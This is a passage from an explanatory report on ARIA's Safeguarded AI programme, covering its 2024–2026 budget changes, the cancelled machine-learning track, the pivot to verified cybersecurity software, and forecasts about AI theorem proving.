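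| Part of the programme | Plan in 2024 | Plan in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tools for writing models, specifications and proofs | Mainly for controlling physical systems | Wider scope, with £18 million more |
| Machine learning | £18 million for one non-profit organisation | Cancelled |
| Applications | Energy networks, clinical trials, telecommunications | Cybersecurity first, physical systems later |

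ARIA gives the programme's total as £59 million both before and after these changes, so it reallocated the £18 million rather than cutting it. That sum is about 31 percent of the total. By comparison, ARIA (2024) offered £3.5 million in its first call, for work on the theory behind the tools.

ARIA meant the machine-learning money to pay for a team that would train AI to write models and proofs with ARIA's tools. Up to five teams had received funding to prepare full proposals. Shortly before the deadline, Dalrymple told colleagues that he would probably select none of them, and ARIA's chief technology officer asked why they did not just stop. In the interview in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that every leading model of the previous twelve months had been more capable than he expected, and that measurements by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems,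 showed the same. He now expected general models to acquire most of the necessary skills without ARIA's help.

Cancelling a competition so late is embarrassing, so the decision is good evidence of what a well-informed funder believed. It is weaker evidence about the whole workflow, because the METR measurements he cited are of software tasks. The 2026 results show he was right about proofs and, for small systems, about certificates, but they do not yet show that he was right about models of physical systems.

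In early 2026, ARIA also dropped its next call for physical applications and turned to cybersecurity. It explained that the physical projects were meant to demonstrate a safer way of releasing AI than a general chatbot, on the assumption that companies might keep the most dangerous models from the public. ARIA wrote that rapid progress had falsified this assumption, and that guaranteed tools were now needed most urgently in cybersecurity. Dalrymple had already cited another advantage in November, the much faster feedback in information technology. He favoured a formally verified firewall as a first demonstration, to protect power grids and water systems whose connections now run over the open internet.

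ARIA does not say that the physical projects failed, so the change is little evidence against modelling the physical world. But it means that one of the few public programmes set up to test guarantees for physical systems is now testing something else first. ARIA let existing projects finish, and one of them, led by the start-up HASH, shows how much of the work still depends on people. The team interviewed more than 80 pharmaceutical industry professionals to model the industry's supply chains, whereas agents formalising Fermat's Last Theorem could find nearly everything they needed in published texts.

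Nora Ammann then took over from Dalrymple, who became an adviser, and published a second thesis in May 2026. In it, ARIA says that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely and the programme will instead try to make society more resilient. Ammann writes that as proving scales up, trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions", and that people must understand and audit these. One part of the programme therefore develops ways to show reviewers hidden assumptions and unusual cases. Another studies how the people affected by a specification can help decide which risks it allows.

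The second thesis acknowledges two of the critics' points. It lists as an open problem how an outsider can know that a proof applies to the system in question, which was Dickson's last objection. It also concedes that how much people can benefit from untrusted agents still depends on how reliable and well aligned those agents are. A checker protects against false proofs, but it cannot make an agent suggest a requirement that everyone else has forgotten.

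By December 2026, ARIA was accepting proposals for verified security software year-round. Funded teams work in eight-week cycles, must state their assumptions about attackers, and hand each verified system to a separate team that tries to break it. The second team looks for problems the proofs don't cover, as the outside tester of lean-zip did. An American military research programme ran similar tests in the 2010s, in which verified software, including the seL4 kernel, withstood sustained attacks aboard a helicopter that can carry a crew.

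### Forecasts that have come due

Few people in this debate attached dates to their predictions, but in 2024 some supporters of provable safety expected language models to prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026. That has come true, as the h1 system has solved most problems in an algebra benchmark at or above the level of PhD qualifying exams.

*Lies, damned lies, and proofs* describes an unnamed computer scientist who believed he had solved a major mathematical problem because Lean accepted most of his proof and marked only a few errors. He made bets on it, but the deadline for settling them passed before he had a finished proof. The paper explains that even a few errors can be fatal because someone proving a theorem must keep its statement unchanged, whereas a programmer can often fix a bug by changing what the program does. An error that resists fixing may mean that the theorem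 is false.

The same essay predicted, without giving a date, that mistaken or dishonest claims would increasingly rest on obscure bugs in proof checkers as AI tools improved. The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture followed about six months later.

Neither Dickson's forecasts about the physical world nor the replies to them have a deadline. The next relevant date is the end of 2027, when ARIA's programme finishes. The second thesis leaves open whether progress by then will justify another call for applications beyond cybersecurity.
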